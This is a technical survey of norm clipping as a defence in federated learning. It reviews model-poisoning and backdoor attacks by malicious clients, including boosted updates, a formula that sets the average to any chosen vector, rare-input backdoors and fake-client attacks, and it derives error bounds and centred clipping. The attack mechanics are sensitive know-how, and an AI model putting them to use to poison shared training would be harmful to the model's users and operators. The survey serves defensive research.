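# Norm clipping of client updates in federated learning: protection against malicious clients and its cost to honest minority clients

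## Federated training and the clipping operation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices or in many separate institutions. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The method suits data that people would rather not upload, such as what they type on a phone keyboard. However, the server cannot see how a client produced its change, and a malicious client can exploit this. In norm clipping, one of the simplest defences, the server shrinks any change longer than a set limit to that limit before averaging the changes. Honest clients with unusual data can also send long changes, and clipping shrinks those as well.

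### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training runs in rounds. The server holds the current parameters as one long vector w. It picks a random subset of clients and sends w to each of them. A selected client i then trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest), moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, and repeats, often for several passes through its data. It ends up with its own parameters w_i and sends the server the difference, its client update:

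Δ_i = w_i − w

The server averages the n updates it receives, adds the average to w, and starts the next round from the result:

w_new = w + (Δ_1 + … + Δ_n)/n

McMahan and colleagues wrote the last step as an average of the clients' models, which is equivalent because every client started from the same w. They also weighted each client by its number of training examples. Equal weights simplify the arithmetic and are the usual assumption in work on malicious clients, as Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) note in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*.

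Clients take many local steps per round because communication limits training more than computation does. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less and treated the burden of computation on the phone as close to zero. They cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending one gradient per round. An update is therefore the sum of many steps, and its length depends on how many steps the client took, how large they were, and how badly the current model fitted the client's data.

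### Clients whose data differ

Honest updates differ by more than chance because real clients' data are not random samples from one common pool. Handwriting is one example. *LEAF* (Caldas, Duddu and colleagues, 2018) divided a public collection of handwritten digits and letters by writer, treating each of the 3,550 writers as a client. The collection has 805,263 images, about 227 per writer. The labels mean the same thing for every client, but the images vary with each person's handwriting. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives stroke width and slant as typical differences between people writing the same words.

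Suppose most writers draw a 7 with two plain strokes and a few add a bar. A model trained mostly on plain sevens will misread the barred ones. When a writer of barred sevens trains the model locally, correcting these errors may move the parameters a long way in a direction that few other clients share. Such differences between clients' data are called heterogeneity, or non-i.i.d. data. The writer of barred sevens is a minority client, meaning an honest client whose data are unlike most other clients' data. The effect can be even stronger when some clients have no examples of certain classes. *SpectralKrum* (2025), which proposes a different defence, describes their gradients as pointing in "legitimately different directions".

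### What a malicious client may want

A malicious client can ignore the training procedure and send any vector it likes. Such clients are called "Byzantine". *ProDiGy* (2025) traces the term to the Byzantine generals problem, a puzzle in distributed computing about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The term also covers broken hardware, since a defence that withstands any vector also withstands accidental ones. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a lot. It knows the current model because the server has just sent it, and many analyses also assume that malicious clients can see the honest updates and coordinate with each other.

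Some attackers want to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, while others want to plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only on inputs they choose. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a text model that suggests a particular restaurant after the phrase "my favorite restaurant is". In the paper's handwriting experiments, the attacker wanted the model to read sevens as ones, but only sevens from certain writers. A general loss of accuracy is easy to notice, but a backdoored model keeps its normal overall accuracy, and the server does not know which inputs to test. Some attacks are hard to classify as either type, such as one that ruins the model for everyone except a small group of clients.

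A plain average gives no protection against either aim. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in two lines. Let client n be malicious, and let U be whatever vector it wants the average to equal. It sends

Δ_n = nU − (Δ_1 + … + Δ_{n−1})

When the server sums the updates, the honest ones cancel and nU remains, which it divides by n to get U. For example, if nine honest clients each send +1 for some parameter and the attacker wants the average to be −5, the attacker sends −59. Nothing limits the size of U, so one client can move the model any distance in any direction. The proof holds for any fixed non-zero weights, so reweighting the clients doesn't prevent the attack unless the server already knows which client's weight to set to zero.

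That construction requires the attacker to know the other updates exactly, but a cruder version works nearly as well without that knowledge. In the attack that Sun and colleagues study, the malicious client trains a backdoored model w*, multiplies the difference w* − w by the number of clients in the round, and sends the result. Honest updates are small late in training, so averaging produces a model close to w*. The attack depends on the extra length this multiplication gives the update, a factor of about 30 in their experiments, which had 30 clients per round.

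### The clipping formula

Norm clipping uses a threshold τ and replaces each update by

clip(Δ_i) = Δ_i · min(1, τ/‖Δ_i‖)

where ‖Δ_i‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The server then averages the clipped updates as before. Clipping of whole client updates entered federated averaging with *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), for the sake of differential privacy, the other main reason to clip, in which random noise hides any single client's contribution. The formula has not changed since. Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DP-LAC*, apply it to the fine-tuning of language models across 1,000 simulated clients.

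With a threshold of τ = 2, the update (0.9, 1.2) has length √(0.81 + 1.44) = 1.5, which is below the threshold, so its multiplier is 1 and it passes unchanged. The update (6, −8) has length 10, so its multiplier is 2/10 = 0.2 and it becomes (1.2, −1.6), with length 2. Its direction is the same, because the second coordinate is still −4/3 times the first. An update of (600, −800) would also become (1.2, −1.6), since extra length beyond the threshold does not change the clipped update.

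A real model has millions of coordinates, but clipping still applies the same multiplier to all of them. Some systems instead clip each layer of the network separately. For example, *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) allows a different threshold for each layer. Layers may then shrink by different factors, which can change the direction of the whole update. Below, clipping means applying a single multiplier to the whole update.

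Clipping preserves the direction of each update but can change the direction of their average. In the example above, the average changes from (3.45, −3.4) to (1.05, −0.2). *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) contains a minimal case in which the average reverses. The case is stated for the gradients of single training examples, but the arithmetic is the same for three clients with one parameter. The values are 4, −1 and −1, with a mean of 2/3. Clipping at 1 turns the 4 into a 1, and the mean becomes −1/3. If the 4 came from an attacker, this is the intended protection, but if it came from the writer of barred sevens, the model has moved away from where the honest average would have taken it. The formula treats both cases the same because it depends only on the update's length.

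Clipping defends against malicious clients only if the server performs it or can enforce it. In privacy work, the client often clips its own update, as in the procedure that Mehmood and colleagues describe. This can protect honest clients' data, but an attacker can skip the step. In the experiments of *PRECAD* (2021), backdoor clients neither clip nor add noise in the setting where clients handle their own privacy protection. Clipping can also limit an update's distance from a point other than zero. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), uses a reference point such as the previous round's aggregate.

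### Discarding long updates

A server could also discard every update longer than τ instead of clipping it. This is stricter against a careless attacker, because a boosted update of length 300 then contributes nothing, whereas a clipped one still contributes a vector of length τ.

The advantage disappears once the attacker knows τ. Under discarding, the attacker's useful choices are exactly the vectors of length τ or less, since anything longer has no effect. Under clipping, whatever the attacker sends arrives as a vector of length τ or less, and it can have any such vector it wants by sending that one. The two rules leave it the same set of contributions to choose from. Sun and colleagues make this argument and adopt clipping on the strength of it, deliberately granting the attacker knowledge of the threshold. (They mention that a server could pick the threshold at random, which would make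 it harder to know.)

Clipping and discarding protect equally well against an informed attacker if the server divides by the same n under both rules. If it instead divides by the number of updates that survive, each honest update it discards increases the attacker's share of the average. The rules also differ in their effect on honest clients, who do not adjust their updates to fit the threshold. Discarding removes a long honest update altogether, while clipping shortens it to length τ and keeps its direction, which is a fair reason to prefer clipping.

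### Clipping each example's gradient inside a client

In the privacy literature, "gradient clipping" usually means clipping the gradient of each training example, not a client's whole update. In the method of Abadi and colleagues, the training program computes a separate gradient for every example in a random group, clips each one, averages them, adds noise and updates the model. The purpose is to limit how much any single example can affect the model. *PAC-DP* (2026) runs this procedure inside each federated client. According to *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025), clipping per example protects one record, while clipping the client update protects the participation of a whole client.

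Per-example clipping indirectly bounds an honest client's update, because each step can be no longer than the learning rate times the per-example threshold. In the handwriting experiments of Sun and colleagues, a client has roughly 100 images and trains for five passes in batches of 20 at a learning rate of 0.1. That makes 25 steps, so with per-example clipping and no noise the whole update could be at most 2.5 times the per-example threshold. However tight the threshold, per-example clipping is no defence against a malicious client, which can skip the local procedure and send any update it likes.

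### Clipping the model's parameters

Model clipping is the remaining source of confusion. It limits the length of the client's full parameter vector w_i instead of the change Δ_i. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can prevent training from reaching the right answer. In one instance of the paper's construction, three clients train a model with a single parameter. Each client's loss is half the squared distance from its own target, and the targets are −0.5, −0.5 and 7. The best shared value is their mean, 2. With a threshold of 1, every clipped model lies between −1 and 1, and so does their average, so the server can never reach 2. If each client moves a fifth of the way to its target in each round, training settles at about 0.57.

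Clipping the updates at the same threshold works on this problem. At the optimum, 2, the three updates are −0.5, −0.5 and 1. None exceeds the threshold and they add up to zero, so the model stays there. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any linear regression problem, some choice of local training settings lets update clipping reach the optimum. But if each client here moves half of the way to its target instead of a fifth, update clipping settles at 0.5, because it now shrinks the update from the one client whose target is far from the others'.

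Model clipping is also a weak defence. A model's parameters are typically much larger than the changes made to them in a round, so a threshold high enough to leave an honest client's model unclipped also lets an attacker make large changes.

### Notation

Notation varies between papers on this subject, and the same letter sometimes stands for different quantities. For example, M is the threshold in Sun et al. and the number of malicious clients in Li et al. The symbols here are mostly those of Karimireddy et al.

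| Symbol | Meaning | Other letters in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of clients whose updates the server averages | K, m |
| f | Number of malicious clients among them | M |
| δ | Malicious fraction, f/n | ε |
| Δ_i | Update from client i, its new parameters minus the ones it received | g_i, x_i, V_i |
| τ | Greatest length an update may keep after clipping | C, M, S, c, λ |
| ρ | Spread of the honest updates: the expected value of ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖² is at most ρ² for any two honest clients i and j | |

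In privacy papers δ has an unrelated meaning, the small probability with which the privacy guarantee may fail.

When the server samples clients at random, f varies from round to round. If 3.3% of all clients are malicious and each round draws 30, there is one malicious client per round on average, but some rounds have none and others have several. Li and colleagues have every client take part in every round, because a random draw could give the attackers a majority.

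The spread ρ comes partly from the randomness of training on small batches and partly from heterogeneity, which would remain even if every writer trained on all of their images at once. The spread alone does not show how large τ should be, because ordinary clipping measures each update's length from zero, and honest updates can be close to one another while all being long. For example, the updates (10, 0) and (10, 1) are only 1 apart, but a threshold of 2 would cut both to about a fifth of their length.

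## How much influence a malicious client keeps after clipping

After clipping, a malicious client can still push the model in any direction, but only a limited distance per round. This limit is easy to derive from the clipping formula. It is harder to determine how much protection the limit gives, because small pushes add up over many rounds and some attacks need only small pushes. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2019, and much of the disagreement is about how many clients an attacker can realistically control.

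### The limit in a single round

The server averages n clipped updates. Each has length at most τ, so each client contributes a vector of length at most τ/n to the average. If f clients are malicious, their joint contribution has length at most fτ/n, or δτ, because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. The attackers reach this maximum when they all send the same vector of length τ.

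Suppose 30 clients take part and one of them sends a malicious update of length 300. Without clipping, the update moves the average by 300/30 = 10. With a clipping threshold of τ = 3, it moves the average by 3/30 = 0.1, and so would an update of length 3 million.

These figures compare the actual average with one in which the malicious clients send zeros. Comparing the actual average with the honest clients' own average gives a larger bound. If m is the average of the clipped honest updates and b is the average of the clipped malicious updates, the server computes (1 − δ)m + δb, which differs from m by δ(b − m). Neither m nor b is longer than τ, so the length of this difference is at most 2δτ. It gets close to that only if m and b both have lengths near τ and point in nearly opposite directions.

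The honest average is usually much shorter than τ, because honest updates partly cancel. If 29 honest updates of length 2 were perpendicular to one another, their sum would have length 2√29, about 10.8, and would contribute 0.36 to the average. The attacker controls only one client in 30, but its contribution of 0.1 is more than a quarter as large.

Drawing more clients per round lowers τ/n, the most one attacker can move the average, but doesn't change δτ, the most all the attackers can move it together. With 300 clients instead of 30, one attacker can move the average by only 0.01 instead of 0.1. However, if the same share of clients is malicious, the round will contain about ten attackers, who can together move it by 0.1.

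The bound τ/n also requires equal weights. Under the original weighting by number of training examples, the server relies on the number each client reports. If 29 clients report 100 images each and an attacker reports 10,000, the attacker gets 78% of the total weight. With τ = 3, it can move the average by up to 2.3 instead of 0.1. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks, uses equal weights for this reason.

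### Small pushes over many rounds

The limit applies to each round separately, so an attacker who takes part in every round and always pushes in the same direction can move the model by Tτ/n over T rounds. In the example, 100 rounds of 0.1 add up to 10, the distance the unclipped update moved the model in one round.

Honest clients usually push back, though, and a case with one parameter shows how much this helps. Let x be the parameter's distance from the value that suits the honest clients' data. Suppose that each honest update moves it a fraction r of the way back, while each malicious update moves it outwards by τ. One round then changes x to

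x − (1 − δ)·r·x + δτ

The drift stops when the two pushes balance, at x = δτ/((1 − δ)r). With one attacker among 30 clients and τ = 3, the parameter settles about 1 away from its proper value if r is 0.1, and about 10 away if r is 0.01. If the honest clients' data do not affect the parameter, r is zero and the drift continues at 0.1 per round for as long as the attack lasts. A backdoor on inputs that no honest client holds is close to this case.

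In a neural network there is a further complication. Once the attacker has shifted the model, honest clients start the next round from a different place and send different updates than they otherwise would have. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, derived a bound on the total effect. They assume that shifting the model by some distance changes each coordinate of the honest update by at most c times that distance. With d parameters, the final model then lies no further from the unattacked one than

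Λ · (1 + dc)^Λ · (size of the malicious contribution per round)

where Λ is the sum of the server's learning rates over all rounds. For the malicious contribution they use δτ, so halving the threshold halves the bound. (Strictly, their theorem adds up absolute coordinate values, which can come to √d times the Euclidean length that clipping limits.)

For realistic models the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Panda and colleagues calculate c = 1/4 for a single-layer network. With 1,000 parameters and ten rounds at a learning rate of 1, the factor in front of δτ is already about 10^25. They acknowledge that the bound may not be tight, and actual drift is certainly far smaller. Still, the bound shows why limiting the updates in each round does not automatically limit the change to the final model. Clipping at a fixed threshold also keeps no record of earlier rounds, and Karimireddy and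 colleagues proved that attackers can divert training under any rule that keeps no such record.

### The 2019 experiments

Sun and colleagues ran the first detailed test of clipping as a defence against backdoors, and later papers mostly dispute their result. They drew 30 clients per round from 3,383 people. The backdoor made the model read sevens written by 30 chosen people as ones, about 300 images in total. Unlike earlier researchers, they allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens, so those clients could undo part of the damage.

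In most runs one attacker appeared at fixed intervals, ranging from every round (a malicious fraction of 3.3%) to every tenth round (0.33%). Sun and colleagues also tried drawing attackers at random, which gave similar results, though the fixed schedule was slightly better for the attacker. Without a tight enough clipping threshold, the backdoor's success depended largely on the share of attackers and declined once that share fell below 1%. The attack also became harder as the number of chosen writers rose from 10 to 50, since the model had to learn more exceptions without losing its ordinary accuracy.

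The comparison tested thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 against an attacker who knew the threshold τ and took part in every round. These thresholds limit the attacker's effect on the average to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 respectively. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits, but a threshold of 5 did not stop it.

This was a good result for clipping, but the conditions were easy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so a threshold of 3 left nearly all of them untouched and, unsurprisingly, accuracy hardly changed. Sun and colleagues did not test a threshold low enough to shorten typical honest updates, so the experiment does not show how much harm a tight threshold would do.

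They also tested clipping together with a small amount of random noise, which they called weak differential privacy. They added much less noise than privacy would require, because the aim was only to disturb the backdoor. They kept the threshold at 5, which had failed by itself, and added independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate. The backdoor became much less effective, and accuracy on ordinary digits fell only a little. (The text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but the plot gives it as the standard deviation, which would mean considerably less noise.) They had no method for choosing the threshold or the amount of noise, and left that as an open problem.

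The noise has reduced accuracy more in other experiments. Panda and colleagues compared defences on an image task without attackers. Accuracy was 90% with no defence and 88% with clipping, but dropped to 70.5% with noise of standard deviation 0.025. A level of noise that is harmless for a small digit classifier may harm a larger model on a harder task.

### Backdoors that need only short updates

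Clipping limits the length of an update but not its direction, so it does not hinder an attacker who can succeed with updates shorter than the threshold. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) showed that some backdoors can be planted this way, using inputs that are natural but rare. One attack made a photo classifier label a particular airline's planes as trucks, and another caused errors on sevens written in the style of old Swedish church records. Honest clients rarely or never have such examples, so their training does little to correct the model's errors on them.

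Wang and colleagues tested clipping on three tasks. The photo task used 10 of 200 clients per round, the digit task 30 of 3,383, and a task of judging the mood of tweets 10 of 1,948. The clipping threshold was 2 for the two image tasks and 1.5 for the tweets, and an attacker took part once every ten rounds. When the attackers controlled what they sent and kept within the threshold, the backdoor succeeded despite clipping and the other defences tested, including weak differential privacy. Attackers who could only change their training data also succeeded against clipping, but more slowly, because their updates were often long enough for the server to shorten them.

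The attack weakened when honest clients held some of the rare examples with correct labels, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of them. This fits the one-parameter case above, where the final drift depends on how strongly honest clients counteract it. It also explains much of the difference from the results of Sun and colleagues, whose honest clients had correctly labelled sevens. Wang and colleagues used a lower threshold and less frequent attacks on the same kind of digits, and the backdoor still succeeded.

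They also gave a theoretical reason to expect short updates to be enough. Neural networks are known to misclassify some inputs after tiny, carefully chosen changes to the input. If a change of size ε is enough to fool the model on each of k chosen inputs, then a change to the weights of a single layer can produce the same errors on the unchanged inputs. The size of that change is at most

ε√k / s

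where s is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations, a measure of how distinct the layer's responses to different inputs are. If ε is small and s is not, the backdoor lies close to the current model. The theorem requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples in total, which is seldom true in practice, so it supports the experiments without explaining them fully.

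Panda and colleagues found clipping just as ineffective against a different backdoor. They simulated 100,000 devices, of which 2% were malicious and worked together, and drew 100 per round. The attackers wanted the model to mislabel 500 chosen images. With updates clipped to a norm of 5, they succeeded on every chosen image in all three image datasets. The attack also had a 100% success rate in a test on handwriting from 35,000 simulated devices, 1,000 of them malicious. Panda and colleagues proposed adding a second step to clipping, which applies only the largest coordinates of the averaged update in each round. This cut the success rate in the three image datasets to between 2% and 23%, but the same setting lowered accuracy by about 10 points in a run without attackers.

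The next table gives the average value of δτ per round in these tests, assuming equal weights.

| Test | Malicious share of updates | τ | δτ | Backdoor despite clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, sevens from 30 writers | 3.3% | 3 | 0.10 | Stopped |
| Sun and colleagues, same sevens | 3.3% | 5 | 0.17 | Succeeded |
| Panda and colleagues, 500 chosen images | 2% | 5 | 0.10 | Succeeded |
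| Panda and colleagues, all sevens | 2.9% | 5 | 0.14 | Succeeded |
| Wang and colleagues, one airline's planes | 1% | 2 | 0.02 | Succeeded |
| Wang and colleagues, sevens in a rare style | 0.33% | 2 | 0.007 | Succeeded |

Attacks on rare inputs succeeded at values of δτ 5 to 15 times lower than the value that stopped another attack. The comparison is rough, because a distance of 0.1 can mean different things in models of different sizes. Still, a server operator cannot tell from δτ alone how much protection clipping gives. Whether honest clients have data that contradict the backdoor matters at least as much.

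Wang and colleagues tested Krum, a defence that considers the direction of updates as well as their size and keeps only the update closest to the others. It blocked the attackers who could only change their data, but it also rejected honest clients with unusual data. In one run, an honest client held 588 correctly labelled photos of another airline's planes. Krum kept rejecting that client's updates, and the final model was poor at recognising those planes. The noise in weak differential privacy weakened the backdoor but also lowered overall accuracy, and accuracy fell most on correctly labelled photos of the rare planes.

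### Attacks with many fake clients

To lower accuracy for everyone, an attacker has to overcome the honest clients on the kinds of data they all have, which takes more influence. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) studies an attacker who gets that influence by using many fake clients. The attacker registers fake phones rather than breaking into real ones, and free software can emulate several at a time on an ordinary computer. The fake clients have no real data and know only the models that the server sends them.

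The attack is effective because all the fake clients pull towards the same bad model in every round, so their pushes accumulate. Cao and Gong compared it with two other attacks, one in which fake clients send random noise and one in which they try to reverse the model's most recent change. They used a collection of shopping records, with 1,000 real clients and 100 fake ones. The server used the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each coordinate before averaging. The consistent attack lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by at most 4. Cao and Gong suspect that the updates in the weaker attacks point in different directions from round to round and partly cancel out.

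They then added clipping and tested it on a collection of clothing images, with the same numbers of real and fake clients. The server clipped every update and then took the trimmed mean. Without an attack or clipping, accuracy was 0.85. Under attack, the highest accuracy at any threshold was 0.68, at a τ of about 100. Lower thresholds narrowed the gap between the attacked and unattacked models, but mainly by making the unattacked model less accurate, because they shortened more honest updates. When the server used a plain average instead of the trimmed mean, accuracy stayed close to that of random guessing.

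So no clipping threshold works well against this attacker, because a high one leaves the fake clients too much influence and a low one damages training even when nobody attacks. However, the experiment assumes a very large malicious share, 100 of 1,100 clients. The main disagreement with the study most favourable to clipping is over whether a real attacker could control that many.

### How many malicious clients to expect

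Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that researchers had been testing defences against unrealistic attackers. Earlier attack studies commonly assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a realistic maximum for attackers who control what a phone sends, and 0.1% for attackers who can only tamper with its data. At their estimate of $25 per device, even 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million in hardware, before the cost of adapting the malicious code to each new version of the app. An attacker with that kind of access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords.

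When very few clients are malicious, most rounds contain no attacker. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, it draws an attacker about once in 200 rounds. In the rounds between, honest clients' updates can undo the attacker's effect on the model.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks that try to lower overall accuracy on handwriting, photos and shopping records, with between 1,000 and 34,000 clients. With clipping, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point when up to 1% of clients were malicious, a hundred times the share they consider the realistic maximum for attackers with full control. More elaborate rules did no better, and some require far more computation because they compare every pair of updates. At 10% malicious clients, attacks did real damage, but clipping did better than the trimmed mean on handwriting.

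They also looked for slow accumulation by running 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious and in full control of their updates. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping, and not at all with two more elaborate rules, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum. This modest loss is what one would expect from a rule that lets a small part of every attack through. The attackers' total allowance in that run was 0.1% × 5,000 × τ = 5τ. In Cao and Gong's experiment, the total would have been about 18τ if the server had used the plain average, and the experiment lasted only 200 rounds, which left honest clients much less time to correct the model.

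Shejwalkar and colleagues measured an attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. This favours the defence, because it hides the failure when an attacker ruins a model that has trained well for a long time. The problem matters most for plain averaging, which they also called highly robust at realistic shares of malicious clients. Cao and Gong object that one attacker drawn near the end of training can wreck an unprotected model, and that security should be judged by such cases even if they are rare. Most of that objection does not apply to clipping, because a single late update can move the clipped average by at most τ/n.

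Their other objection is harder to dismiss. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks mass fake accounts, and they argue that an operator who cannot should fix that before using federated learning. Cao and Gong consider fake clients the cheaper and more likely attack. The two experiments are consistent, because clipping works when the operator can verify that each client is a real device and fails when an attacker can register a tenth of the clients from a few computers.

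Shejwalkar and colleagues don't answer Wang and colleagues either, since they leave out backdoors. In a separate set of runs, Wang and colleagues varied how often the attacker took part, down to once in 100 rounds. The backdoor took longer to appear when the attacker took part less often, but it still appeared if training went on long enough. With ten clients per round, once in 100 rounds is 0.1% of updates, which is within the range Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic for attackers who tamper only with data.

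### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly supported the complaint about unrealistic tests. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated well-known attacks on images, text and tables under conditions closer to actual use. Several attacks that had looked reliable became unstable or reduced the model's ordinary accuracy enough to be noticeable. Results also varied more between datasets.

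Part of the reason is that many earlier studies guaranteed the attacker a place in each round. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the server randomly selects 10 of 100 clients, and an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. The fixed schedules used by Sun and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are much milder, but they also mean the attacker doesn't have to rely on random selection. Chen and colleagues tested the attacks with plain averaging, so their results don't measure the effect of clipping.

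Dao and colleagues found errors in the published code of several backdoor attacks. One attack used image values outside the range of real images and became much weaker once this was corrected. Another study used the same data to train and test the backdoor. Dao and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on whether the malicious clients share one dataset, a detail that most papers leave out. None of these errors concerns the rare-input attacks of Wang and colleagues, but they are a reason to treat high success rates in this literature with some caution.

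The success of newer attacks still depends on the share of clients that are malicious. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack in which the malicious clients do not need to cooperate, and tests it with malicious shares from 1% to 30%. One test simulates 10,000 clients, of which the server draws 1% per round. The damage grows with the malicious share until the model is nearly unusable. Even the lowest share, 1%, is 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers with this much control.

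For attacks on overall accuracy, the evidence favours clipping as long as the operator can keep the malicious share well below 1%, and the remaining disagreement is about whether operators can do that. A low share is less reassuring for backdoors on rare inputs, where the results of Wang and colleagues still hold. Few operators seem to be acting on either conclusion. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, 11 list no protection against malicious updates, and the other three list Krum or a related rule.

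## Error bounds when honest clients share one distribution

The theory of clipping starts by bounding how far the server's result can land from the honest clients' average in a single round, whereas experiments with attacks measure a model's accuracy after many rounds. The analysis is easiest when all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. There are then no minority clients, and honest updates differ only because each client trained on different random examples. Clipping still introduces error, because it shortens some honest updates that are long by chance.

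### Honest length cut off and malicious length let through

Clipping causes two kinds of error. It cuts length off honest updates, and it lets through a length of up to τ from each malicious one. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, bound the total. They study networks without a server, in which each device combines the vectors of its neighbours, but the calculation is the same for a server. Let honest client i send the vector z_i with weight ω_i, and let the malicious clients have a total weight of b. In a plain average of n clients every weight is 1/n and b equals δ. The server wants the honest sum Σω_i z_i, where Σ runs over the honest clients only. What it computes is the sum of everyone's clipped vectors, which differs from the honest sum by at most

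Σ ω_i (‖z_i‖ − τ)₊ + bτ

Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total length that clipping removes from honest updates, and bτ is the most that the malicious clients can contribute. The error reaches this bound when all the separate errors point in the same direction.

Suppose there are ten clients with equal weights. One is malicious, and the nine honest updates have lengths 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6.

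| τ | Honest length cut off | Malicious length let through | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The bound is lowest for thresholds between 3 and 6, where clipping shortens exactly one honest update. If the server raises τ by a small amount h, every honest update that is still clipped regains length h, and the malicious clients gain at most bh. Raising τ therefore lowers the bound as long as the clipped honest clients have more total weight than the malicious ones, and raises it once they have less. At the best threshold the two weights are about equal, so if all clients have the same weight, the server clips about one honest update per malicious client.

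### A formula for the threshold

A formula for τ follows from replacing each (‖z_i‖ − τ)₊ with ‖z_i‖²/τ, which is never smaller. Write S for Σω_i‖z_i‖², the weighted sum of squared honest lengths. The error is then at most S/τ + bτ, and setting the derivative to zero gives

τ = √(S/b)

At this threshold both terms equal √(bS), so the squared error is at most 4bS. In the example, S is 5.8 and the formula gives τ = 7.6, which is larger than the norm of every honest update. The error is then at most 1.52, although the table shows that 0.6 is possible.

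Much of this slack comes from the replacement. Because (‖z_i‖/2 − τ)² cannot be negative, (‖z_i‖ − τ)₊ is also at most ‖z_i‖²/(4τ). The same steps then give half the threshold, ½√(S/b), and a quarter of the squared error, bS. In the example, the threshold becomes 3.8 and the error is at most 0.76. Gaucher and colleagues prove the bound bS differently, using the threshold at which the clipped honest weight is exactly b. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a factor below 1 in front of bS.

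A real server can't compute either threshold because it doesn't know which clients are honest. It can instead clip the longest updates until their total weight is 2b. With f malicious clients and equal weights, it sets τ to the length of the 2f-th longest update. At most f of the 2f longest updates come from malicious clients, so at least f come from honest ones, and the squared error is at most 2bS. With 30 clients and three attackers, τ is the length of the sixth-longest update. If the attackers keep their updates short, all the clipped updates come from honest clients.

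Gaucher and colleagues point out that a threshold fixed in advance cannot give a guarantee of this kind. The bound is proportional to S, so when honest updates shrink towards zero late in training, the malicious contribution must shrink with them. With a fixed τ, it can still be as large as bτ.

### Centred clipping

S depends on the lengths of the honest updates, so it can be large even when they agree closely. Measuring each update from a reference point v near their mean, instead of from zero, removes this problem. The average squared distance of the honest updates from v is their variance plus the squared distance between v and their mean, which is small for such a v.

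Centred clipping, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The server starts from a reference point v, by default the result of the previous round.
2. It subtracts v from each client's vector x_i and clips the difference to length τ.
3. It averages the n clipped differences and adds the average to v.
4. It can repeat steps 2 and 3 with the result as the new v.

In symbols, one pass computes

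v_new = v + (1/n) Σ clip(x_i − v)

with the sum over all n clients. Ordinary norm clipping is a single pass with v = 0.

Suppose two honest clients send (10, 0), two send (10, 1), and an attacker sends (−100, 0). The honest mean is (10, 0.5). With τ = 2, ordinary clipping gives only about (1.2, 0.08). Centred clipping from v = (9, 0) clips each update's difference from v instead. It leaves the honest differences unchanged, shortens the attacker's to (−2, 0), and gives (9.4, 0.4). A second pass, starting from that result, gives about (9.48, 0.48). More passes bring the first coordinate to 9.5, where the four honest differences of 0.5 cancel the attacker's −2.

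The reference point is necessary for any guarantee that depends on the spread ρ alone. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proves that a server cannot get such a guarantee by applying one fixed function to each update separately and averaging the results. If all honest clients send the same vector x, the spread is zero and the server must return exactly x, whatever the attackers send. The function must then give the same output for every possible malicious vector, which makes it constant, and a constant function cannot return x for every x. Norm clipping at a fixed threshold is a rule of this type. The argument does not apply to centred clipping, because v and τ can carry information about where the honest updates are.

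### A lower bound for every rule

The lowest error that any rule can achieve is hard to determine because the spread limits only the average distance between honest updates, and a few of them may lie much further out. If every honest update were certain to lie within ρ of the reference point, clipping at τ = ρ would leave honest updates unchanged, the attackers could shift the average by only about δρ, and the squared error would be of order δ²ρ².

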